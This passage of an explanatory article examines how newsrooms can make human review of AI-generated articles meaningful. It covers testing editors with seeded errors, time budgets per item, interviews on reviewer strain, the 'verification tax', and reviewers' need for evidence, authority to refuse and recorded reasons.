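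When serious mistakes are rare, a newsroom can't tell from an editor's approvals whether the editor is reading the articles. If one AI-generated article in 100 contains a serious mistake, an editor who approves everything unread will still be right 99 per cent of the time. The newsroom could test the editor by adding 20 articles with known errors to the queue over a month and blocking them from publication. If the editor caught 12, the catch rate would be 60 per cent, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent.

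### Ninety-six seconds an item

Even a well-trained editor is limited by the time available. An editor who reviews 300 items in an eight-hour shift without breaks has 96 seconds for each. Reading 250 words takes about a minute, which leaves roughly half a minute to open the source, find the relevant passage, compare it with the article and decide whether the subject has had a fair chance to reply.

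If a proper check takes eight minutes, one editor can do 60 in an eight-hour shift, and 300 items need five editors. A newsroom with one editor could instead give 280 routine items a minute each and the 20 riskiest items ten minutes each, which also takes eight hours. That seems much better than giving all 300 items 96 seconds each, but someone has to decide which 20 are risky. If software decides, a mistake could mean that an accusation of corruption gets the same one-minute check as a weather report. Simple rules would help, such as always having the editor do the longer check on any story that accuses a named person.

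In August 2026 the Reuters Institute published Ramaa Sharma's interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Almost every newsroom still treated human oversight as its main protection against AI's mistakes, and several interviewees described the strain. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, said that editors now scrutinise text they would once have published comfortably, and that this is tiring them. Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted work its staff have to review. Annika Ruoranen, who used to be responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, worried about the middle managers she asked to oversee AI, who already had too much to do.

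These are the impressions of people Sharma chose to interview, and none gave an error rate. Even so, Scroll's limit is persuasive because the company gives something up by imposing it. A newsroom that believed its editors could check any amount of text would have no reason to introduce one.

Other incentives push towards more output. A survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, which Sharma cites, found that the most common measure of AI's success was efficiency, with 42 per cent reporting time saved. Christian Broughton, chief executive of *The Independent*, told an industry event that editors who make full use of its AI tools are "six times more economically productive", according to Press Gazette. He may have been talking more about revenue than the number of articles. If he meant articles, an editor who used to spend 30 minutes on each would now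 have five minutes.

Bucy and Ebrahimi call the time that journalists spend checking AI output a "verification tax". At the BBC, rewriting a local story in the house style can take about 30 minutes. If AI cuts that to five minutes but a careful check takes another 15, the saving is ten minutes, not 25. A manager who has promised 25 will be tempted to shorten the check.

Editors can't detect some problems by checking articles one at a time, however long they spend on each. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told Sharma that nobody can tell from one translation whether a system uses male pronouns too often, but that 10,000 translations would show it. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, also wants people to look for patterns across a system's output. This kind of review would suit the EBU's story scores or a filter's rejected press releases.

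### What a reviewer needs

Time helps a reviewer only if they can reach the evidence. When Reach tested its drafting tool on a 35-page planning document about a mill, the tool's ten-paragraph draft opened with a detail from page 33, that a local café would also be demolished. That was good news judgement, and a hurried reporter might have missed the detail. Reach published the story on Facebook, and an account its content chief, David Higgerson, gave to Press Gazette suggests that the woman who runs the café learned of the plan only then. Checking the draft against the document would have confirmed every fact in it, but the reviewer of such a story also needs a phone number for the café and enough time to call before publication.

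Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. An editor who has to approve 300 items by six o'clock, or who needs a manager's permission to hold one back, can stop very little. Refusing should be as easy as approving, and the newsroom should by default hold any item that nobody has reviewed. This would delay some harmless stories, so a newsroom might reasonably make an exception for football results, as long as it labelled them where the law required it.

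The last requirement is a record of reasons. For a routine item, the reviewer's name and the time may be enough. For an accusation against a named person, the reviewer should note which sources they opened, what they changed and why they thought publication was justified. Twenty seconds of notes on each of the 300 items would take 100 minutes, more than a fifth of the shift, but a minute on each of the 20 riskiest would take 20 minutes. If one of those stories turned out to be false, the newspaper could use the note to help explain its decision to the person it had named. The note would also protect a reviewer who had asked for more time and not got it, because the newspaper could no longer blame the reviewer alone.
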